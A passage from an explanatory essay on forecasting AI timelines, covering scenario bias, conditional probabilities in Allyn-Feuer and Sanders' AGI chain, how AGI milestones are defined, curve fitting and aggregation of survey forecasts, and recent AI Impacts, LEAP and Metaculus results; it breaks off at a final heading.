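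The longer list could have produced that result by reminding physicians of illnesses they had overlooked. A second experiment left less room for this explanation. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians and asked each of them how likely one of four outcomes was. Their average estimates were 14% that he would die in hospital, 26% that he would leave but die within a year, 55% that he would live between one and ten years, and 69% that he would live longer than that. Exactly one of the four has to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. The physicians overestimated the probability of whichever outcome they were asked to consider.

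If four groups of officials each read a detailed account of a different AI future and estimated its probability, the four estimates could easily add up to more than 100%. Officials who read about only one future, whether runaway progress or a plateau, will probably overestimate its likelihood.

The effect extends to decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students a case of fever and headache that included a sentence about possible diagnoses. When the sentence mentioned only sinusitis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also listed four more serious conditions, 32% did. Experience doesn't remove the effect. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), splitting one hypothesis about a client into four equivalent ones more than doubled the probability that experienced auditors gave it.

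Support theory doesn't predict every judgement correctly. It implies that people's probabilities for two exhaustive alternatives will add up to 100%, and the medical students' estimates of whether the heart patient would survive his hospital stay added up to 99%. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found some pairs that added up to more than 100% and others that added up to less, so a fixed discount can't correct for the effect. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. An organization that publishes one long story of an AI catastrophe could follow that advice by describing the slower and duller futures in as much detail.

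### Experts, scenarios and training

Experts are too slow to change their minds, which is one reason to give them scenarios. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock divided political experts into hedgehogs, who explain events with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when events surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Few experts of either kind considered, without prompting, that their view of the world might be wrong. A scenario written from another point of view might force them to consider it.

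Tetlock tried this with experts on the futures of Canada and Japan. Working through scenarios for different outcomes made their opinions less rigid, but the probabilities they then gave added up to more than 100%, as support theory predicts. Foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs. They were usually the better forecasters, but their openness to other possibilities also led them to give too much probability to too many of them.

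In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) tested scenario training by comparing people's forecasts with actual events. They were part of the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the US intelligence tournament. In the tournament's first year, which began in September 2011, they randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The comparison covered 1,593 people, who made forecasts on 85 questions that closed that year, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

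The scenario course taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. The probability course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources, and watch for overconfidence. People who took the scenario course were more accurate than those with no training, and people who took the probability course were more accurate than the scenario group by a statistically significant margin.

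The researchers also published scores grouped by when people made their forecasts, for questions open at least a month. They used Brier scores, which measure error, so lower is better. Some volunteers worked alone, some could see others' forecasts, and some worked in teams. The table gives the simple average of the three groups' scores.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
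| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Scenario training reduced error by about 9% in the first week, but only 1% in the middle period and 2% in the last week. Probability training reduced it by 11% to 14% in all three periods. It makes sense that scenarios would help most at the start, when forecasters are still working out what could happen, though Mellers and colleagues did not test this pattern separately.

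The scenario course also taught people not to expect too much change, and not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%, which is the mistake Tetlock's experts made. The trial shows that people can think in scenarios and still forecast well when they are also taught these probability rules. It doesn't show what happens to people who only read a vivid story. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so the trial also provides little evidence about forecasts that run for decades.

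The first-year results may overstate the advantage of probability training over scenario training. Mellers and colleagues dropped scenario training in the second year and kept the probability course. But in *Better forecasting*, Collins describes later research on all four years of the tournament and puts the improvement at around 10% for both kinds of training.

Other experiments have looked for benefits besides accuracy. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after constructing scenarios, which is useful because most people's ranges are too narrow. In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made management students less susceptible to framing, the effect of a choice's wording on what people choose. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found that experts judging long-range investments changed their opinion of an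 investment according to how well it did in the scenario they had considered, but scenarios did not reliably make them less confident.

Managers who give wider ranges and are less swayed by wording should make better decisions, even if they can't say which future is most likely. But none of the three studies scored forecasts against what later happened, so they don't show that scenarios improve people's predictions. The investment result also shows how much depends on which scenarios planners choose, since a story that happens to suit a project will make that project look better.

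### Multiplying the steps

People who know about the conjunction fallacy will be tempted to correct for it by multiplying probabilities. If a scenario needs ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the scenario is unlikely even though each step is likely.

But steps in a story about AI are rarely independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds. Every step has a 95% chance in the favourable kind, perhaps because AI turns out to be easy to improve, and a 65% chance in the unfavourable kind. The average for each step is still 80%. The chance of the whole chain is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, in the favourable world and 0.65¹⁰, or about 1%, in the unfavourable one. The average of the two is about 31%, nearly three times the figure for independent steps.

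The difference arises because each success makes it more likely that the world is the favourable kind. Before anything has happened, a forecaster should give the first step 80%. If it succeeds, the probability of the second step rises to 83%. After nine successes, the forecaster should be almost certain of being in the favourable world and give the tenth step 94%. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 31%. Multiplication is a sound method as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, so it is a mistake to use 80% for every step.

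Even 31% is only the probability of this particular chain. If the same ending can come about in other ways, its total probability is higher. Showing that AI 2027 is unlikely to happen exactly as written therefore does not show that superintelligence is unlikely.

### A chain of ten for 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied the method to an AI milestone. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had done well in several forecasting competitions. They estimated the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, which gives the running totals below.

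| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers find the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Good, cheap robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
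| War doesn't stop it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't stop it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression doesn't stop it | 95% | 0.4% |

The answer depends on a demanding definition of AGI. The contest described it as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and to require large-scale use by 2043. An AI that outperformed people at everything but cost too much to replace them would not count. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected astonishing progress by 2043 and thought AI would probably meet the full definition by 2100.

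The lowest estimate in the chain is the 16% for cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80% chance that AGI would need computing power within a factor of 10,000 of the human brain's. They thought that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and that 15 years of hardware progress would make them at most about 100 times more cost-efficient. For the algorithms, they relied partly on 31 past predictions about self-driving cars, of which 27 had proved too optimistic and four were still undecided. They concluded that early progress in a field is weak evidence that engineers will soon solve all of its problems.

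They admit that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds", and that theirs could be unfair if it overlooked other routes to transformative AGI or used ordinary probabilities where it needed conditional ones. They deny that it does either. They say they described the steps generally enough to cover any algorithm or approach, although they assume that AGI will run on ordinary electronic chips. They also say their estimates describe a world already on course for AGI, where companies build chip factories and power stations much faster than today, but governments are also more likely to regulate AI, and war is more likely because rivals fear being left behind.

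This is a good defence against the crudest version of the objection. Success at one step doesn't have to make every later step easier, and in their chain it makes regulation and war a greater danger. So the probabilities don't have to rise with each step the way they did in the example with two kinds of world.

The estimate for chip production is more doubtful. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they are most uncertain at this step about how much computing power AGI needs. If it needs about 100,000 silicon wafers, manufacturing them will be easy, but if it needs a billion, it will be nearly impossible. The cost step depends on the same unknown. If AGI costs less than $25 an hour, it probably doesn't need enormous computing power, so producing enough chips should be easier too. They say their 46% estimate takes the earlier steps into account, but it may not do so fully. However, raising it to 80%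 only moves the final estimate from 0.4% to 0.7%.

Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. An AI that took ten years to learn a job could still replace many people, because its owner could copy it once it had learned. If AI doesn't need to learn faster than people, the probability rises to 1%. If the definition covered only mental work, the robot step would drop out too, and the probability would be 1.7%. Also raising the cost step from 16% to 60% gives about 6%. No single change makes the probability high, but the changes aren't independent. Much more efficient algorithms could make the learning, cost and chip production steps easier at once.

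The length of the list may also have affected the estimates. Five of the steps are events that could derail progress, and together they imply a 62% chance that at least one does. Someone asked only whether anything would derail AI by 2043 might well give a lower figure. As in the experiments with doctors, spelling out the ways to fail can make failure look more likely. The list could still produce the more accurate estimate if it reminds people of real dangers, but a forecaster should ask the question both ways and try to explain any difference.

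The more serious problem is how confident Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are in the whole set of numbers. Suppose a reader thinks they are probably right, but gives a 10% chance to a more optimistic view in which each of the ten steps has a 90% probability. On that view, the probability that all ten steps succeed is about 35%, so the reader's overall estimate is 3.8%, more than nine times theirs. If the reader gives the two views equal weight, the estimate is about 18%. To stay below 1%, the reader has to give the more optimistic view less than a 2% chance.

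Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise forecasters to avoid extreme confidence unless they have a strong argument, such as a law of physics. They have one for part of the cost step, because the energy efficiency of chips is approaching physical limits. But they describe both the algorithms and the speed of learning as "hard to say", and war and regulation depend on political decisions. Their list is a useful reminder of how much has to go right by 2043, but it doesn't justify the level of confidence in their title.

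## Defining the milestone

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders arrived at less than 1% partly because they used a demanding definition of AGI, which included physical work and large-scale use. Someone who expects AI to outperform most office workers by 2035 needn't disagree with them. To compare two forecasts of AGI, a reader needs to know what each forecaster counts as AGI.

### The clairvoyant's questions

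Forecasters can check whether a question is clearly defined by imagining a clairvoyant who sees everything that will ever happen but can't read the questioner's mind. The question passes this clairvoyance test if she could answer it without asking what anything means. "Will AI reach human level by 2035?" fails because she would need to ask which humans and which tasks it refers to. She would also need to know whether one system must do everything or a thousand specialised ones would be enough, and whether an AI counts if it costs ten times as much as a person or never leaves the laboratory.

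Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether and when a forecast event has happened. The question "Will the US government report unemployment above 10% for any month of 2035?" is almost precise enough to resolve, but it doesn't specify whether later revisions count. A careful author would add "as first published".

When a question fails the test, each person who answers it has a slightly different event in mind, so the average of their answers doesn't describe any particular event. Nobody can score the forecasts when the date arrives either, because anyone who seems to have been wrong can say they meant something else. But passing the test isn't enough, since the unemployment question is precise and a "yes" still wouldn't show whether AI had caused the job losses.

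### Capability, deployment and effect

Many misunderstandings come from mixing up three stages. Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, distinguish them. The first is capability, when an AI system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is deployment, when people build that ability into widely used products or ways of working. The third is transformation, when AI begins to have a measurable, large-scale effect on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries.

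The stages can be far apart. Manufacturing productivity took two to four decades to rise after American factories switched to electricity. AI may spread much faster, since companies can distribute software almost instantly. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

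Different policies also depend on different stages. A dangerous capability can do harm before many people use it, so safety measures have to respond to the first stage, whereas labour policy can follow the third. Sarma and colleagues cite 2024 exercises in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had left.

### Eight definitions

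Much of the evidence on expert opinion comes from AI researchers' forecasts of two milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL), in the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The forecasting website Metaculus has two more. The easier one was originally posted as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the site later renamed its target "weakly general AI". The harder one is the "first general AI system". Manifold, a prediction market, has a copy of that question titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

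The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers AGI forecasts by AI experts and by people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The AI Futures Project uses milestones for automating AI development, including the Automated Coder (AC) and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

| Milestone | Test | Who uses it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
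| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues | Capability |
| FAOL | For every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people | Grace and colleagues | Capability |
| Weakly general AI | One system passes a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver medal, scores 90% on a test of common-sense language, reaches the 75th percentile in SAT maths, and learns to explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play | Metaculus | Capability |
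| First general AI system | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembles a complex model car from instructions, averages 90% on exam questions from many fields, and solves 90% of interview-level coding problems at the first attempt | Metaculus, Manifold | Capability |
| AGI | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation; most of the expert panel must agree that it exists | Forecasting Research Institute | Capability |
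| Transformative AI | AI changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Holden Karnofsky, who proposed it in 2016, and later forecasters | Transformation |
| AC | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | AI Futures Project | Capability |
| SAR | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI | AI Futures Project | Capability |

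Seven of the eight measure capability, and none measures deployment across the economy. A government that wants to know when AI will affect employment can't learn this directly from most of these forecasts. It also needs an estimate of how long employers will take to adopt the technology.

The AC and SAR milestones concern an important question, whether AI has become more valuable to AI development than the people who do it now. But both depend on choices that no company is likely to face, so even a clairvoyant who could see every real event would have to guess what the company would have done.

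### Sixty-nine years between two similar questions

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116. The 69-year gap is surprising because the definitions are so similar. Both require unaided machines to work better and more cheaply than people. Both exclude cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

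The main difference is that one question is about tasks and the other is about occupations. Since an occupation consists largely of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close.

The result appeared in more than one survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a combined forecast from 2016 of 122 years until FAOL and about 45 years until HLMI. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2022.

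Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the 69-year gap, and some of their possible explanations look weak. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. But respondents would have to expect an extraordinarily long disruption for that to account for most of the gap.

Manual work doesn't seem to have been the obstacle most respondents had in mind, although they may have thought of it when they read "occupations" and not when they read "tasks". When the survey asked them to name an occupation that AI would automate late, they most often named computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in the sciences.

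*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after AI had surpassed humans at every task. Respondents would have had to ignore the instructions to answer that way, or to estimate when employers would replace people. The second mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it when they describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment.

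The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job has a specific reason to expect a later date. Similarly, doctors in Redelmeier and colleagues' experiments gave illnesses more probability when the researchers listed them. But this explanation wouldn't show which date is better, because the list of jobs may have led people to exaggerate the obstacles to automation, or the shorter question may have let them overlook some.

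Whatever the cause, a journalist could truthfully report either that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people within about 25 years or that they expect it to take more than 90.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) provide a cleaner comparison in *Forecasting Transformative AI* because they changed only the threshold. In 2018 they asked people at three AI conferences when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people do for pay, at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of reaching those levels in 10, 25 and 50 years. By these median forecasts, moving from 90% to 99% of tasks would take another 25 years, as long as reaching 90%.

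If a milestone's definition contains the word "every", its date will depend on a few unusually difficult tasks. AI might transform the economy long before it masters them.

Forecasters also use the same name for different milestones. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined HLMI as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is much less demanding than doing every task better and more cheaply. Their respondents' median date was 2040, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. The wording may explain only part of the difference, because the two surveys also questioned different groups. The dates therefore don't show a change of opinion about one event.

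### Passing the test too early, or too late

A precise milestone usually stands in for something harder to measure. Suppose a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games is meant to test whether AI can work out new situations as well as people do. A forecaster asks whether any AI will score 95% on it by the end of the year.

The clairvoyant would need to know which harness to use before answering the question, even though it looks precise. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it can help the model keep track of what has happened so far. The same model might score 60% with a standard harness and 97% with one its developer had built for it.

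The lower score would be the fairer comparison between models. But customers use models together with other software, so the higher score might be a better guide to what a complete system can do.

If the forecaster allowed the developer's harness, the answer would be yes. But the model might still be unable to do most people's jobs, which require much more than solving puzzle games.

Metaculus's question about the first general AI system has similar problems. 80,000 Hours points out that the definition is both too strict and too lax. It requires robotics, which lags behind other AI, so a system that could do every remote job might still fail because it couldn't assemble a model car. But it leaves out long projects and original scientific insight, so a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The question could therefore resolve years after the change that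 people care about, or years before it.

Small differences in wording can change whether a system qualifies. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a version from March 2026 that requires an average of 90% on the exam questions. Manifold says its question follows Metaculus's criteria, but its version also requires at least 75% in every subject. A system that averaged 92% but scored 60% in one subject would meet the exam requirement in the March 2026 version but not in Manifold's.

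The weakly general AI question shows that a test can remain unmet for reasons that have little to do with AI. One of its requirements refers to the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. Metaculus resolved its separate question about that medal, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "Ambiguous". Another requirement involves a 1980s video game that AI companies have little commercial reason to test their best models on. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions still showed August 2028 as the forecast for weakly general AI.

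### Milestones that matter but never resolve

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord prefers to forecast when AI will be capable enough to change civilisation dramatically. He gives as examples AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this point because it matters most for planning. People usually want their work to pay off before then, since the upheaval would probably disrupt plans that would pay off later.

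The clairvoyant would have trouble with all three examples. She could see whether an AI took over, but not so easily whether one could have. Whether people are "permanently unemployable" depends on what employers do for decades afterwards. Technological progress has no agreed unit, so she would have to ask how to measure a doubling. The three milestones could also be reached many years apart. The first concerns what AI is able to do, while the other two concern its effects.

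Ord accepts that terms like AGI are vague but thinks they are still useful. He compares forecasters to hikers who see a mountain rising into the clouds. As they climb, the mist thickens so gradually that they can't say when they entered the cloud, but they were still right to bring ropes for the poor visibility. In this analogy, AGI is the cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above it.

But Ord admits that the concepts become much less useful as people get close to them. He mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that current AI should already count as AGI. He would set the bar a bit higher, but he agrees that the point is debatable.

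How much the vagueness matters depends on who is using the forecast. Ord's 80% range for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100, so a year or two of doubt about the boundary hardly matters to someone choosing a career. The same vagueness could be disastrous for a treaty that takes effect "when AGI arrives". Governments would argue about the definition just when they needed to act, and any government that wanted to delay would have an excuse.

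One alternative is to forecast something easier to check, such as AI that could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Ord objects that a planner would then need a second forecast, of how that event relates to the dangers they care about. He adds that the date would depend heavily on the last few jobs, some of which may stay with people for legal or personal reasons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the last few per cent of tasks added a lot to their respondents' estimates, which supports his second point.

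Gruetzemacher and colleagues defined transformative AI as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, while noting that researchers had not agreed on any threshold. They left the term out of their questionnaire and asked about shares of tasks instead. This gave respondents a clearer question, but they asked about work AI could feasibly do, while their definition is about work AI has taken over.

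A vote can settle a vague question without making it precise. Metaculus allows a committee of the question's author and two AI experts to decide whether a system has met its criteria, and the Forecasting Research Institute relies on its panel. The clairvoyant could answer either question by looking up the result of the vote, but the forecaster has to predict how the voters will judge as well as how the technology will develop. Voters may also raise their standards as AI improves.

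According to Sarma and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, and score AI systems against a well-educated adult instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The scores show partial progress, but they don't establish what would happen to employment or security at 80%, or even at 100%.

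Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments watch for narrower events, such as an AI system completing a software project lasting several weeks on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Governments could act on these without first agreeing on what AGI is. The second event still needs a more precise definition, because half of AI research could mean half of the hours, experiments or lines of code.

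## Turning judgement into a probability distribution

Most AI experts have never written down a timeline distribution, so researchers ask each respondent for a few dates or probabilities, fit a curve to those answers, and combine everyone's curves into one. The wording of the question and the method of combining the curves can each move the headline date by a decade or more.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

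Researchers can fix the probabilities and ask in how many years the milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, or fix the years and ask how likely it is to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, they get three points on a curve that rises towards 100%, and a consistent person's answers to both sets of questions would lie on the same curve.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks half of its respondents for years and the other half for probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers from the 2023 survey about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents asked for years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. Those asked for probabilities gave a median of 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years.

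Answers to the question about retail salespeople showed a similar effect. Respondents who gave probabilities put the median chance that AI could do the job by 2043 at 50%. About 85% of those who gave years put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier.

Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The raw HLMI answers differ by 20 years between framings at the 50% point. Nobody knows which framing produces better forecasts, so AI Impacts combines them. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on these questions undefined or unstable, and it is hard to argue that someone has a firm belief about 2043 if reversing the question would change their answer that much.

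### From three points to a curve

Suppose a respondent gives 5, 20 and 50 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% points, which were the median answers for HLMI in 2023. To find this person's probability for any other year, researchers need a curve that passes close to all three points. AI Impacts and Gruetzemacher and colleagues both used the gamma distribution, which can rise to a peak and then fall away in a long tail of late dates. Its probability density after t years is:

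f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

Here k controls the shape, θ stretches the curve over more or fewer years, and the denominator, which includes the gamma function Γ, makes the total probability 100%. With k = 1.5 and θ = 17, the probabilities at 5, 20 and 50 years are about 10%, 50% and 88%, which is a good fit. The curve also implies a 24% chance within ten years, a figure the respondent never stated.

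Other answers fit less well. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%. Yet the squared error is no larger than if the curve had given 60% where the respondent said 50%.

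Adamczewski prefers a measure called log loss, where p is the stated probability and q the fitted one:

L = −Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

Log loss heavily penalises a curve that gives a probability near 0% or 100% when the respondent didn't. The 99.98% fit exceeds the lowest possible loss by about 26 times as much as the 60% fit. Adamczewski also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither log loss nor the flexible curves changed the combined forecast much, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

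### Three forecasters and three dates

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara give these probabilities that a milestone will arrive by the end of each year.

| | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 85% | 92% |
| Ben | 4% | 20% | 50% | 72% | 95% | 98% |
| Cara | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 30% | 50% |
| Average | 15% | 24% | 38% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Median | 4% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 85% | 92% |

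Ann's forecast reaches 50% in 2035, Ben's in 2040 and Cara's in 2120, so the median of their dates is 2040. If a researcher averages their probabilities for each year instead, the combined forecast reaches 50% in 2050, even though the individual forecasts are the same.

Averaging the dates would give 2065, or 4692 if Cara had answered with the year 10,000. The same problem arose in the 2023 survey, where the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) was about 784,000 years and the median was 70. Researchers therefore avoid averaging dates.

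The two usual methods also give different results away from the halfway point. The average probability for 2030 is 15%, mostly because of Ann, while the median is 4%. For 2080 the average is 70%, because of Cara's doubts, while the median is 85%. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the survey data, where the average starts higher and ends lower than the median, so the median produces a more confident forecast.

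Averaging makes sense if one of the three may be right and nobody knows which. The median limits the effect of absurd answers, but it does the same to an unusual view from someone who knows more than the others. Adamczewski chose the median partly for convenience, since it gives the same answer whether it is taken over the probabilities or the dates, and he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. A planner deciding how much to prepare for 2030 would do better with the average, because the median would be 4% whether Ann's forecast were 40% or 90%.

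Some statisticians recommend taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more influence. Forecasts of 1% and 10% then combine to 3.2%, compared with an ordinary average of 5.5%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% combine to 1.0%, compared with 5.05%. But a single answer of 0% can reduce the whole forecast to zero, and many of the AI researchers answered 0% or 100%.

Combining different questions can change the result even more. Adamczewski considers HLMI (2047 in the 2023 survey) and FAOL (2116) two wordings of the same question, so he gave them equal weight and took the median. His combined forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

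He expected most people to repeat only one date whatever the researchers published. He found seven academic articles that cited either result, of which six gave only the HLMI forecast and none gave only the later one. A combined date would make selective citation harder, but it would also hide how much the wording matters. Quoting both original dates is more honest, if there is room.

### The latest forecasts

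Three regular sources provide most of the widely quoted dates. The table gives their most recent results.

| Source | Who answers | When they answered | Date of 50% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 for HLMI, 2098 for FAOL |
| LEAP | A panel of experts, and forecasters with strong records | April–May 2026 | 2050 for experts and 2047 for the forecasters, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
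| Metaculus | About 1,900 users of the site | Up to 26 July 2026 | October 2032 for the first general AI system |

AI Impacts has carried out four surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio describes the fourth survey in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). For that survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and removed people it had invited by mistake.

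The forecast date for HLMI was 2061 in the first survey, then 2059, 2047 and 2042 in later ones. The expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years passed between the first and last surveys, and the other 19 reflect a change in the forecasts. The forecast date for FAOL also moved earlier, from 2116 in 2023 to 2098.

Researchers answered the fourth survey at the end of 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. The 2042 date therefore reflects their views before they had seen any of the AI systems released in 2025 or 2026.

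LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, responds faster. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that track the views of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. The institute published the panel's AGI forecasts in June 2026, a month or two after collecting them.

Its median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both views would give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.5 × 80%). Their overall probability would reach 50% some years later, when the conditional forecast reached 62.5%. So the unconditional median, which is the fairer comparison with AI Impacts, is later than 2050.

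Asking a panel to predict its own opinion can also cause confusion. An earlier LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked experts to estimate what share of the panel would choose each description as the closest match. The average estimate for rapid progress was 23%. According to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this figure as the probability of rapid progress, then reworded it after criticism.

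The share of the panel expected to call progress rapid is different from the probability of rapid progress. An expert might be certain of a borderline outcome that 23% of the panel would call rapid, or might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) also criticised how the question made people choose among the three scenarios.

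Metaculus users can make and revise forecasts at any time, so the site's forecasts can respond to news within days. In 2020 its median date for the first general AI system was 2062, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). By July 2026 the median had moved to October 2032. But Metaculus defines this milestone as a list of four tests, so the date can't be compared directly with 2042 or 2050.

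Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) covers a later Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five years. The middle respondent therefore expected it by about 2031. That is 11 years before the AI Impacts date, but Cybernews used an easier milestone, asked nearly two years later and had far fewer respondents.

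### Who replies

Around 90% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited to the fourth survey did not reply, and nobody knows whether researchers' expectations about HLMI affected who replied. Suppose 30% of all those invited expected HLMI before 2040, and 16% of that group replied, compared with 8% of everyone else. The overall response rate would be about 10%, as it actually was, but people who expected HLMI before 2040 would make up 46% of respondents.

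A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, raised a similar concern about the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. The commenter suggested that researchers who weren't worried about AI might have ignored the invitation, and that they would probably have answered differently. The survey team had checked for bias and found that most groups replied at similar rates.

In the discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results*, one participant suggested collecting demographic information about people who don't reply, then checking whether the same characteristics predict respondents' answers. This could reveal some kinds of bias but miss others, because two researchers of the same age, country and seniority can have opposite views about AI, and only one of them may reply.

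A survey's forecasts also depend on who is invited. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two general AI conferences. Researchers who think human-level AI is close have more reason to attend a conference about it. Portfolio reports that the fourth AI Impacts survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and journals the survey recruits from.

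Those employees may have very different expectations. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the public and staff at Anthropic, a leading AI company, which published the research. It found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Staff know more about AI than most people, but they chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, and they may benefit financially from that progress. It is hard to know how much of the gap comes from better information.

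### Why a large sample can mislead

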